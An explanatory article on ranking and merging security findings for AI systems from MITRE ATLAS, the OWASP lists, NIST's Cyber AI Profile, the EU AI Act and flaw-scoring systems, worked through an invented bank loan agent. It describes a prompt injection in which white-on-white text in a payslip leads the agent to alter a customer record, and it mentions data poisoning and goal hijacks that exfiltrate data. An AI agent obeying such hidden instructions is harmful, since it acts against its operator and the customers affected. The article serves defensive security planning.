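# Merging findings from several AI security frameworks into one ranked remediation plan

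## What is a finding, and what is a ranked remediation plan?

In computer security, remediation means fixing a system's weaknesses. A ranked remediation plan lists fixes in the order an organisation intends to make them. Organisations need the ranking because flaws turn up faster than they can repair them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29,004 new software flaws were published in 2024, up from 25,059 two years earlier. It also cites a survey of more than 600 security professionals, 67% of whom felt they had no time to deal with every flaw. The respondents wanted "a risk-based and prioritized list of actions".

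An organisation may check one AI system against several security frameworks, perhaps one because its security team knows it well and another because the law requires it. Each check produces its own ordered list of problems, and somebody has to merge the lists into a single plan.

### Findings and frameworks

A finding is one recorded weakness, missing safeguard or unmet duty in a particular system. A usable record identifies the affected part of the system and includes the evidence, the source (which framework, and who applied it) and the rating, if the source supplies one. A general worry that attackers can manipulate AI agents becomes a finding only with evidence from the system, such as a saved test run in which a doctored file made its agent change a particular record.

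A framework is a published list or method for checking a system, and four kinds matter here. Threat-based frameworks, such as ATLAS from the US non-profit MITRE, list what attackers do. Control-based frameworks, such as the Cyber AI Profile from the US standards institute NIST, set out the safeguards a system should have. Vulnerability-based frameworks cover either types of weakness, as in the lists from the security foundation OWASP, or individual flaws, each with a score. Regulatory frameworks, such as the EU AI Act, are laws or binding rules that set requirements for a system.

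### An invented bank agent with six findings

Suppose a bank in the European Union runs an agent, a language model that can use software tools as well as write text. The agent reads the documents that loan applicants upload, drafts assessments of their creditworthiness, and can change customer records. Staff check it against several frameworks and get six findings.

| | Finding | Evidence on file |
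|---|---|---|
| A | Instructions hidden in an uploaded document make the agent change a customer record | The test document and the altered record |
| B | The tool that changes records has wider permissions than it needs | The tool's access settings |
| C | The library that serves the model has a published flaw with a score of 9.8 out of 10, reachable only from the internal network | A scanner's report with the library's version number |
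| D | The agent's actions leave no log | A test session with no entries afterwards |
| E | The fine-tuning data has no record of origin | A data inventory with the origin column empty |
| F | There is no procedure for a person to override the agent | The operating manual and interviews with loan officers |

Finding A is a prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text where a language model will read it and the model acts on the text as if it were an instruction. The weakness exists because the operator's instructions and the applicant's documents reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read. At the bank, someone adds a line to a payslip in white type on a white background. A loan officer sees an ordinary payslip, but the agent extracts all the text, including the white line, and calls the tool that changes records.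 The tool accepts the call because the agent has permission to make it.

The fine-tuning in finding E is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, in this case the bank's old loan files. Without a record of where the examples came from, nobody can rule out that an outsider planted some of them.

These are different kinds of problem. A is an attack that works today, C is a flaw in somebody else's product, and D and F are things that should exist but don't. Some may also be reported more than once. For example, a checklist of safeguards and a legal review could both turn up the missing logs, with different wording and ratings.

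### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

People often use "severity", "likelihood", "risk" and "priority" interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion about rankings. Severity is how bad the result is if someone exploits a weakness. Likelihood is how probable exploitation is within a stated period. Risk combines severity and likelihood for a particular organisation. Priority is the place of a finding or fix in the order of work.

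A less severe weakness can be the larger risk. In a made-up example, an attack on weakness X would cost a company €2,000,000, and the company estimates a 0.1% chance of one in the next 30 days. An attack on weakness Y would cost €100,000, with a 10% chance in the same period. X is twenty times as severe, but the expected loss, which is probability multiplied by cost, is €2,000 for X and €10,000 for Y, so Y is the larger risk.

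The stated period matters too. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, stretch a 30-day probability to a year with the formula

$$P_{365} = 1 - (1 - P_{30})^{365/30}$$

which rests on the assumption, naive by their own description, that the 30-day figure stays constant. Applied to the example, it gives a 1.2% chance for X and 72% for Y. If each attack can happen at most once, the expected losses over the year are about €24,000 and €72,000. Y is still ahead, but by a factor of three where it had been five.

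Priority depends on effort, deadlines and staff as well as on risk. If the fix for X takes an hour and the fix for Y takes three weeks of rebuilding, the company may sensibly do X first.

Most ratings also carry less numerical information than the euros in this example. "Low, medium, high" is an ordinal scale, whose values have an order but no defined distances between them. This is still true when the values are written as digits, and a higher digit doesn't always mean a higher risk. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's Exploitability Index, which goes from 0 for flaws that attackers already exploit to 3 for flaws they are unlikely to exploit.

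Adding ordinal ratings can make the ranking depend on the numbers used to code them. Suppose one finding has a high and a low rating from two frameworks, and another has two mediums. If low, medium and high are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both findings total 4. With 1, 2 and 5, the high-and-low finding ranks higher, by 6 to 4. With 1, 4 and 5, the finding with two mediums ranks higher, by 8 to 6. All three codings preserve the order of the ratings, so there is no basis in the ratings for preferring one result to another.

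### Four tools from ordinary software security

Four tools for judging flaws come up repeatedly in work on prioritisation. All of them were developed for published software flaws, each of which has an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, called a CVE ID. Of the bank's six findings, only C has a CVE ID.

**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores severity from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. A formula calculates the score from an analyst's answers about how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complicated the attack is, whether a user has to do something first, and how much damage follows to confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS "severity" is therefore slightly broader than the definition above, because it includes ease of attack as well as damage.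 The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023 and was still the newest that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed in August 2026. Version 3 remained more widely used in 2025, according to Koscinski and colleagues.

Most people see the base score. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, sets the default values for current threats and the user's own environment to the worst case, and users can then adjust them. So C's 9.8 doesn't account for the bank's internal network unless someone at the bank adjusts those values. Jacobs and colleagues stress that the base score was never meant to reflect overall risk, and complain that organisations use it that way anyway. Their example is the payment card industry's security standard, which at the time required a fix for every flaw scoring above 4.0.

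**EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The score comes from a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. Its inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, mentions online and whether public exploit code exists. Because the scores are probabilities, a flaw scored 0.2 is estimated to be twice as likely to be exploited as one scored 0.1.

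The original 2019 model predicted exploitation over the next twelve months. Jacobs and colleagues found evidence of exploitation for only 921 (3.7%) of the 25,159 flaws in its data. Version 5 came out on June 15, 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that performance rose from 0.514 in version 4 to 0.633 in version 5, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. Empirical Security runs the model, so this is a developer's own test.

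An EPSS score estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw anywhere in the world. It doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or the defences of any particular organisation. Even a high score for C wouldn't show whether attackers could reach the bank's internal network.

**SSVC**, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, does away with the number. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An analyst answers a few questions in a decision tree and arrives at an action. CISA's own tree has four outcomes, which CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* defines as follows:

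- Track: no action for now; fix within the standard update timeline.
- Track*: the same timeline, but watch the flaw more closely.
- Attend: involve supervisors and fix sooner than the standard timeline.
- Act: involve the organisation's leadership as well and fix as soon as possible.

Finding C shows how the tree works. Suppose there is no public exploit code or sign that anyone has exploited the flaw, that an attacker would gain total control of the library, and that the impact on the bank's mission is high because the bank regards lending as an essential function. The decision then depends on whether attackers could reliably automate the attack, and is Track* if the answer is "no" and Attend if it is "yes". In its guide to the tree, CISA (2022) tells analysts that one effective barrier is enough for a "no", such as the component not normally having an open connection to the internet. The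 answer can change even if C does not, because a barrier no longer counts once another unpatched flaw lets attackers past it. Analysts may not answer "unknown" and have to pick the most reasonable assumption.

SSVC has other trees for other users. The tree in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* fits the bank better because it is for organisations that run software made by others. Its outcomes are Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle and Immediate. On that tree, a flaw with no known exploitation and no public exploit code, in a system with restricted access, never gets beyond Scheduled, however grave the human impact. Even a flaw with a "critical" score of 9.8 can therefore be left for routine maintenance.

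CISA has since switched to deadlines. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026), a June 10 directive that binds US federal civilian agencies, bases urgency on whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. The matching table, in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, ranges from "3 days", with a forensic investigation in the worst cases, to "fix on system upgrade". C would get 60 days if attackers can automate the attack and would otherwise wait for the next major upgrade. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for an upgrade. The directive does not bind a European bank, but the bank could still use the table.

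The **Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog** is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA started it in 2021 and still adds and edits entries, so findings should always be checked against the latest release. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be listed. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or a researcher's demonstration does not. Absence from the catalog is weaker evidence than presence, because a flaw that attackers are using is left out if it has no remedy.

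0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a tracker, counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, roughly one for every 175 flaws with an EPSS score. They include a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for AI-assisted labelling of medical images, which CISA added on November 23. If CISA added C, the deadline in the 2026 table would shrink to 14 days. It would shrink to three days, with a forensic investigation, if attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

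The other five findings, A, B, D, E and F, concern the bank's own configuration, data and procedures. They have no CVE IDs, so they cannot have EPSS scores or appear in the catalog. An analyst could try to work out a CVSS score for A, but it is much harder to see what a score would mean for F, because attackers do not exploit a missing override procedure the way they exploit a faulty library.

### What the plan has to deliver

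The bank needs a ranked list of fixes so that the people doing the work know what to start on and what comes next. A fix is an action that removes or reduces one or more findings, so there may well be fewer fixes than findings.

Each place in the order needs a reason that someone else can check, such as "C waits for the next upgrade because only internal machines can reach it and we know of no exploitation." Anyone who doubts this knows which facts to check, and the bank knows to move C up if a network change exposes it to outside machines or CISA adds C to its catalog. "C is fifth because its combined score was 6.1" is hard to dispute or update because it leaves those facts out.

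Each of the six findings must lead to a fix or to a recorded decision to wait or accept the problem. If the bank sorted its findings by EPSS score, the plan would have one entry, because only one of them has a score. Careless merging can also drop a finding. If someone combined A and B under the heading "agent makes wrong changes to records", the bank might install a filter for hidden text and close the entry, even though the record-changing tool still had all its permissions.

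## How does each kind of framework decide what matters most?

Some security frameworks have no ranking, and the others are ranked by different methods, so coming first means something different in each. MITRE does not rank the attacks in ATLAS. OWASP ranks types of weakness by a vote of practitioners, and in 2026 it began adjusting the vote with incident data. NIST gave priority numbers to the safeguards in its draft Cyber AI Profile, then proposed dropping the numbers a few months later. Under the EU AI Act, a bank must meet every duty that applies to it.

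### MITRE ATLAS: attacks without a ranking

ATLAS is a public catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. Its main entries are techniques, such as "Poison Training Data" and "LLM Prompt Injection" (LLM means large language model). MITRE groups the techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting into a system or getting data out of it. The catalogue also includes mitigations and case studies of documented attacks.

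MITRE compiles all this with outside help. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 companies, five of them banks, for contributing to the latest phase of work. The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 101 in the May 2026 release (MITRE, 2026). New versions now come out monthly, so a finding that cites ATLAS should include the version.

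ATLAS techniques have no severity ratings. The ATLAS website shows the tactics as columns that run roughly from the attacker's first research on a target to the final damage. A technique further to the left comes earlier in an attack but isn't necessarily more or less dangerous.

The nearest thing to a ranking is a label called technique maturity, which MITRE added in September 2025. It has three levels:

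- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise (a staged attack to test defences) or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

Users can filter the catalogue by these levels, which Cunningham and Dotter recommend for prioritising. The levels give only a rough indication of likelihood, because a technique that attackers have used once gets the same label as one they use every day. They also don't account for the damage an attack does or the defences of any particular system. Like CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, the levels use evidence from around the world, but ATLAS has a lower standard of evidence, since a researcher's demonstration can be enough for the middle level.

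An assessor who uses ATLAS therefore has to supply the order. One way is to write out attack paths, which list the steps from an attacker's starting point to the damage. For finding A at the invented bank, the path runs from the doctored payslip to the altered record. ATLAS has entries for both steps in between. The agent obeying the hidden line is LLM Prompt Injection, and its call to the record-changing tool is AI Agent Tool Invocation. The bank knows that the agent and the tool behave this way because it has the test document and the altered record. The attack is also easy to start, since anyone can apply for a loan.

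The attack path for C, the flaw in the library that serves the model, starts inside the bank's internal network, so an outsider would first need another way in. Nobody at the bank has tried to exploit the flaw. Given these facts, an assessor can reasonably rank A above C.

Assuming a different attacker would change the order. A dishonest employee may already be on the internal network and may have easier ways to change a record than doctoring a payslip. An assessor who worries mainly about employees could therefore put C first. A threat-based list should state which attacker the assessor assumed, because otherwise two assessors can disagree about C's rank even when they agree on every fact about it.

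Testing an attack path takes effort, but without a test, assessors are partly guessing whether it works. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on scripted attacks that defenders can run against their own AI systems. The first scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots, and the scripts let the tester choose the model. A successful run would justify a high ranking much better than a maturity label would, because it shows that the attack works on the system under review.

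### The OWASP lists: votes and incidents

OWASP publishes two lists of ten for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications deals with software that has a language model as one of its parts. Its 2026 edition came out in early August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the full order and the moves since the 2025 edition:

| 2026 | Entry | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes the model act against the operator's intentions | 1 |
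| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of confidential or personal data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Untrustworthy models, data or components from others | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Use that runs up costs or blocks the service | 10 |
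| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or software rely on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other text that users shouldn't see | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable stores a model draws text from | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing model output to other software without checks | 5 |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for 2026 the project also looked at actual incidents. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the company this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence the ranking.

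The vote still counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders explained that the list is meant to express a consensus, and that a single odd year of incidents could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people. Even at one quarter, the incident data can move an entry when it differs widely from the vote.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but on raw incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work so hard to stop prompt injection that few clear cases reach a public database.

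This may well be right, but we can't tell from the incident count, which would also be low if prompt injection did less harm than practitioners fear. The count could also depend on how incidents are classified. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to other harms, including leaks of sensitive information, so a single incident can fit two entries. If finding A became public, one classifier might file it under prompt injection because of the hidden text, and another under excessive agency because of what the agent could do.

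The three-quarters rule also can't be a plain average of positions. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents, the best position outside the top ten. Its average would be

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If sensitive information disclosure came second on both, its average position would be 2 and it would take first place. Prompt injection kept first place, so the calculation must use something other than average position, such as vote shares in which prompt injection had a wide lead, or include a correction for the effect of defences. Anyone who wants to reuse the OWASP order in a formula should find out which, because that determines how much the gaps between positions mean.

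Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote and near the top in the incident record, which Invicti reports was the widest gap in that direction. It rose two places, to seventh. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says such gaps arise because the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Practitioners' view of misinformation may also be out of date. A wrong answer used to appear in a chat window, where a person could ignore it, but now it may go straight into another program.

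The rankings of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency have firmer support, because the vote and the incidents placed them in broadly similar positions. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names excessive agency as the clearest case of this agreement. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objected to its new position. He told ReversingLabs that AI systems need a good deal of agency to find and repair their own faults, so limiting it could leave them less secure. His objection concerns the remedy more than how often excessive agency causes harm, and it seems weak for the bank's agent, because an agent that drafts loan assessments doesn't need wide permissions over customer records to repair itself.

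The second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dates from December 2025. It covers systems in which the model can act by using tools, keeping memory between sessions, and affecting other systems. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors and over a year of research and review for it. OWASP also designed the entries in response to incidents, such as hidden prompts that made AI assistants quietly send data to outsiders, which come under the first entry, Agent Goal Hijack. Experts used their judgement, informed by such incidents, to order the entries, roughly as OWASP did for the LLM list before it had enough incidents to count.

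The bank's agent falls under both lists, and finding A fits the first entry of each, prompt injection in one and goal hijack in the other. This is weaker confirmation than matching two independent lists would be, because the same OWASP project publishes both, and hidden instructions in a document are a standard example of both entries.

### Why a place on a general list is not a rating

Neither OWASP list rates any particular system. The voters have never seen the bank's agent, and the incidents happened to other organisations. An entry's position is a reasonable guide to where a tester should look first in an unfamiliar system, but once the tester has looked, the evidence from that system is worth much more. For example, the first-ranked entry covers both finding A and a prompt injection that only makes a chatbot write a rude poem.

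Severity can vary widely within a single entry. According to Invicti, the 2026 document rates hidden context exposure, eighth on its list, anywhere from informational to critical, with the worst cases letting an attacker run code on the system. A critical case of the eighth entry deserves attention before a trivial case of the first.

An entry's position also depends on the other entries. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth, the largest fall on the list, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more kinds of failure. Patel thinks the entries above it had become more urgent and that output handling was still unsafe. An organisation's serious finding of this kind in July 2026 was just as serious in August.

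A change of edition can reverse the order of two findings. Suppose the bank files B (the record-changing tool has wider permissions than it needs) under excessive agency and E (the fine-tuning data has no record of origin) under data and model poisoning. In the 2025 edition, poisoning was fourth and excessive agency sixth, so E comes before B. In the 2026 edition, excessive agency is third and poisoning fifth, so the order reverses even though nothing at the bank has changed. If the bank relies on list position, its plan should at least record which edition it used.

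The order of the risks also differs from the order in which to fix them. Prompt injection is first, but the main recommendation in the 2026 edition is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. For the bank, this means narrowing the tool's permissions, which is the fix for B. A team that worked down the list might spend months on filters for hidden text before narrowing the permissions.

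### The NIST Cyber AI Profile: priorities for safeguards

The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework consists of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, and NIST calls the most detailed ones Subcategories. One of them, PR.AA-01, is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published the preliminary draft in December 2025. It looks at the outcomes from three angles, or focus areas:

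- Secure: protecting the organisation's own AI systems.
- Defend: using AI for cyber defence.
- Thwart: withstanding attacks in which the attacker uses AI.

The NIST draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in each focus area. Priority 1 is high, and the organisation should typically act at once if it has the resources. Priority 2 is moderate and comes next. Priority 3 is "foundational", which means generally important but perhaps less urgent, though NIST warns that it doesn't mean low. These priorities are much closer to an order of work than anything in ATLAS, but they apply to outcomes in general, not to findings in a particular system.

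A single outcome can have a different priority in each focus area. The slides in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) give PR.AA-01 a priority of 1 for Secure, 2 for Defend and 1 for Thwart. Under Secure, AI systems may need their own identities so that the organisation can trace their actions. Under Defend, AI can flag unusual logins that older rules might miss. Under Thwart, AI makes it easier for attackers to get hold of credentials. An assessor who uses only one of these numbers has to know which focus area the finding belongs to. Findings about the bank's loan agent belong mainly under Secure, because the agent is a system to protect and not a defensive tool.

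The numbers come from consultation and reading. Megas and colleagues describe a public workshop in April 2025 and three working sessions that August and September, one for each focus area, to identify priorities. More than 6,500 people had joined the project's mailing community by December, according to NIST. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May working session explains that the references beside each entry also informed its priority. Like the OWASP vote, the numbers reflect informed opinion, but there is no incident record to check them against. They don't measure how much harm follows when an organisation lacks a safeguard.

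### The argument over NIST's numbers

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many people found the priorities unclear. They asked for better definitions, different terms, an extra level, an account of how NIST had arrived at the numbers, and an explanation of what it means when one outcome has different priorities in different focus areas. In NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a working session on April 28, the team set out four options:

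1. Keep three levels, with better definitions and consistent use.
2. Add a fourth level for things an organisation should do before everything else.
3. Replace priority with a measure of how far AI changes the usual security practice.
4. Remove the priorities and keep the explanations and references.

NIST prefers the fourth option. Its most persuasive argument is that the right order depends on the user. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and answer to different regulators, so a single priority number for all of them will often be wrong. NIST also points out that AI changes fast enough to make the priorities outdated, and that some earlier profiles for particular technologies, such as satellite networks, don't include priorities.

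An organisation may also want to use the Cyber AI Profile with another NIST profile, perhaps one for its own sector. If the two have different priority schemes, the organisation has to reconcile them first, and NIST expects organisations to do this in different ways. Companies in the same sector would then lose the common view of risk that the profiles are supposed to give them. The bank already has to reconcile four lists from four kinds of source.

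NIST also worries about budgets, because staff use published priorities to justify spending. If an outcome has a priority of 3 in the Profile but a company considers it critical, the published number could make it harder for the company's security team to get funding for it.

There is a good case for keeping the numbers. Organisations have limited staff, and the essay itself says that priorities can help them decide what to do first. The comments, at least as NIST summarises them, were mostly requests to repair the numbers, not delete them. A large bank can work out its own order from explanations and references, but a small lender with one security specialist probably can't do it as well and may start with whatever is easiest. Without the numbers, the order would still have to be set, by people who often know their own systems better but know less about AI security than NIST's contributors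 do.

The third option would rate how much AI changes a safeguard, not how important the safeguard is, though it is easy to misread as a priority scale. NIST gives the example that encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is no different from encrypting any other stored data. Encryption would therefore score low, even at a company whose model is its most valuable possession. An assessor who sorted findings by this score would rank the most novel problems first, regardless of their importance.

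NIST's next step after the working sessions was to complete an initial public draft, which it had planned to release in 2026. The numbers 1 to 3 come from the preliminary draft, so a list that uses them should name that draft, and whoever maintains the list should check whether a newer draft has kept them.

### ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation sets the order

ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, goes further than NIST's fourth option. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. One annex lists 38 reference controls without ranking them. The organisation must define its own risk criteria, assess the likelihood and consequences of each risk, compare the results with those criteria and rank the risks for treatment. It must then record which controls it uses and justify the ones it leaves out.

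It must consider consequences for individuals and society as well as for the organisation. This could change the bank's order a lot. F, the missing procedure for a person to override the agent, does the bank little harm on most days, but it may decide whether an applicant whom the agent has wrongly assessed gets a mortgage. A bank that gives such harm a lot of weight could defend putting F first, while another bank with the same certificate could put it last.

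A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a process for ranking risks, but much weaker evidence that the ranking is good. The organisation has an advantage over any published list because it knows its own systems and customers, but it also pays for the fixes and so has a reason to rate the expensive ones as less urgent. Written criteria help counter this bias, particularly if the organisation agrees on them before anyone knows the findings.

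### Legal duties have no order of danger

Laws such as the EU AI Act set duties and the dates from which they apply. Lawmakers consider danger when they decide which uses of AI need which duties. The provider or user of a system then has to meet every duty that applies to it, and the law doesn't rank missing logs as worse than a missing override procedure. An earlier date doesn't mean a greater danger either, since lawmakers also consider how long organisations need to prepare. A legal review can therefore list unmet duties and their deadlines, but ranking them by risk requires another source.

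### Four lists for the bank's agent

Suppose the invented bank has four teams check the agent, each with one kind of framework. Their lists look like this:

| Place | Threat-based | Control-based | Vulnerability-based | Regulatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: hidden instructions | B: wide permissions | C: library flaw | D, E and F tied |
| 2 | B: wide permissions | D: no logs | A: hidden instructions | |
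| 3 | E: data of unknown origin | E: data of unknown origin | B: wide permissions | |
| 4 | C: library flaw | F: no override procedure | | |
| Absent | D, F | A, C | D, E, F | A, B, C |

The threat-based team uses ATLAS and ranks findings with outside attackers in mind. A is first because a test has shown that the attack works and any loan applicant could try it. B is second because wide permissions would make any other way of misleading the agent more damaging. E is third because past applicants supplied some of the text in the old loan files and could have planted something in it, though nobody has found any sign that they did. C is last because an outsider would first have to get into the internal network. D and F are not ranked because the team lists only things attackers do, and a missing log or procedure isn't an attack. ATLAS also includes mitigations, but this team used only the techniques.

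**Control-based.** The second team works through the Secure focus area of the NIST draft. The priorities, like the bank, are invented for this example: 1 for the outcomes behind B and D, 2 for E, and 3 for F. The team puts B ahead of D because narrower permissions limit damage, while logs only help people trace it afterwards. F is last because a procedure for overruling credit assessments is only partly a matter of cybersecurity. C isn't on the list because the team checked whether the bank has a process for finding and updating flawed software, and it does. A isn't on the list because nobody on this team attacked the agent.

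**Vulnerability-based.** The third team combines a scanner's output with the OWASP list for LLM applications. C ranks first because its CVSS score is 9.8, which the scanner labels critical. A and B have no CVSS scores, so the team puts them below C and orders them by their OWASP entries, first and third. This order is sensible but poorly supported, because nobody has established that a 9.8 outranks the top entry on an OWASP list. The team records only weaknesses it can demonstrate, so it leaves out D, E and F. For E, it found an empty column in an inventory but no planted examples.

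**Regulatory.** The legal team finds three unmet duties under the EU AI Act, concerning logs, data and human oversight (D, E and F). It has no legal ground for ranking them, so they are tied. A, B and C might have come up under the Act's cybersecurity article, but the team recorded no finding there. It had read the bank's security policy, which looked adequate, but had run no tests.

Each of the six findings is first or tied for first on one of these lists. C is first on one list and last on another, and both teams have a sensible reason for where they put it. If the bank adopted the list of the team it trusted most, that choice alone would determine what it fixed first.

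No list contains all six findings either, and the longest two have four each. Two lists together may still miss some. The threat-based and vulnerability-based lists both lack D and F, while the control-based and regulatory lists both lack A and C. The bank gets all six by combining either of the first two lists with either of the other two, because one team has then looked for ways to attack the agent and another has checked for things that ought to exist.

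Omissions from a list need to be interpreted as carefully as rankings. The control-based list omits C because the team checked the update process and was satisfied with it, but it omits A because the team never tried an attack. If the bank treats both omissions as low ratings, it will take the lack of a test as evidence that A doesn't matter.

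## How far do frameworks and scores disagree when measured?

The four lists for the invented bank disagree about almost everything, but an invented example can't show how much real rankings differ. Researchers have measured this mainly for published software flaws, because many flaws have several scores that anyone can compare. There is less direct evidence on AI systems, and most of it comes from a study of what 16 frameworks cover and a comparison of the OWASP vote with recorded incidents.

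### Four scores for the same 600 flaws

Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly security releases from April to July 2024. They used Microsoft's CVSS base scores and the EPSS scores from July 9. On that day, 142 of the flaws didn't have an EPSS score yet, so comparisons that needed all four systems covered the other 458. A team with two years' experience worked through CISA's SSVC tree for each flaw. Because a flaw's effect on an organisation's mission depends on the organisation, the team recorded three SSVC results per flaw, for low, medium and high impact.

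The fourth score was the Exploitability Index, a research tool that two of the study's authors had built. It combines a neural network's estimate based on the flaw's description with how often attackers have exploited the same product before. Microsoft has a different index with the same name, and Hellsten and colleagues mistakenly attribute this one to Microsoft in their summary of the study.

To measure agreement, the researchers sorted the scores into bins, four for comparisons with SSVC and ten for the rest, and calculated Cohen's kappa:

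$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of flaws that land in the same bin under both systems, and $p_e$ is the share that would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Between different systems, kappa ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. Agreement was not much better within individual types of weakness, with an average kappa between −0.06 and 0.07 for each of the five most common types.

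Kappa exaggerates the disagreement between EPSS and CVSS because it tests whether two scores fall in the same bin, not whether they put flaws in the same order. Suppose four flaws have CVSS scores of 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5, and EPSS scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Both scores rank the flaws in the same order, but kappa is 0 because the CVSS scores fall in the top four bins and the EPSS scores all fall in the bottom one. Most real EPSS scores are very low, so at least part of the disagreement between EPSS and CVSS is a difference of scale.

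Rank correlations avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores. Koscinski and colleagues found a weak to moderate rank correlation between CVSS and both EPSS and the Exploitability Index, and very little between SSVC and the others. The scores overlap somewhat, but not enough to use one in place of another.

The four systems overlapped little at the top of their lists, which matters most to a team with little time. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. Ties make this figure hard to interpret. With ties for last place included, the CVSS top 20 contained 198 flaws, the top 20 for SSVC with high impact contained 279, and the EPSS top 50 contained 102. Four unrelated rankings with lists of that size would share two or three flaws by chance, so five isn't much better.

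The systems also lead to very different workloads. The three highest non-empty bins held four flaws under EPSS and more than half of the 600 under CVSS. Under SSVC, the workload depended on one input, the impact level. Medium impact put 8, 13 and 37 flaws in the top three categories, while either low or high impact put more than 300 there.

### Which scores picked out the flaws that attackers used?

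Koscinski and colleagues also compared the scores with known exploitation, because disagreement alone doesn't show which score is better. Of the 600 flaws, 13 were in CISA's catalog of known exploited flaws. Twelve of the 13 had CVSS scores of 7 or more, but so did over half of the 600, and a system that rates most flaws as serious will rate most of the exploited ones as serious too. Nine of the 13 had EPSS scores below 0.1, three had no EPSS score, and one scored above 0.7.

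Thirteen is a small sample, so the researchers then checked all 1,226 flaws in the catalog at the time. They collected each flaw's EPSS score at the start of every month from May 2021 to December 2024, and kept only the scores from before CISA listed it. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had reached 0.5, and 102 (8.3%) had reached 0.9. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before CISA listed them.

Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS isn't reliable enough to use alone. This is right for anyone who waits for a score above 0.5 before acting. Their evidence is weaker against using EPSS to rank flaws, because many exploited flaws would have low scores even if the forecasts were accurate. Attackers would exploit about one in ten of the flaws that score 0.1, and so many flaws have low scores that these exploited ones would add up. A better test of the ranking would be whether the flaws that attackers later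 exploited had scored higher than the rest.

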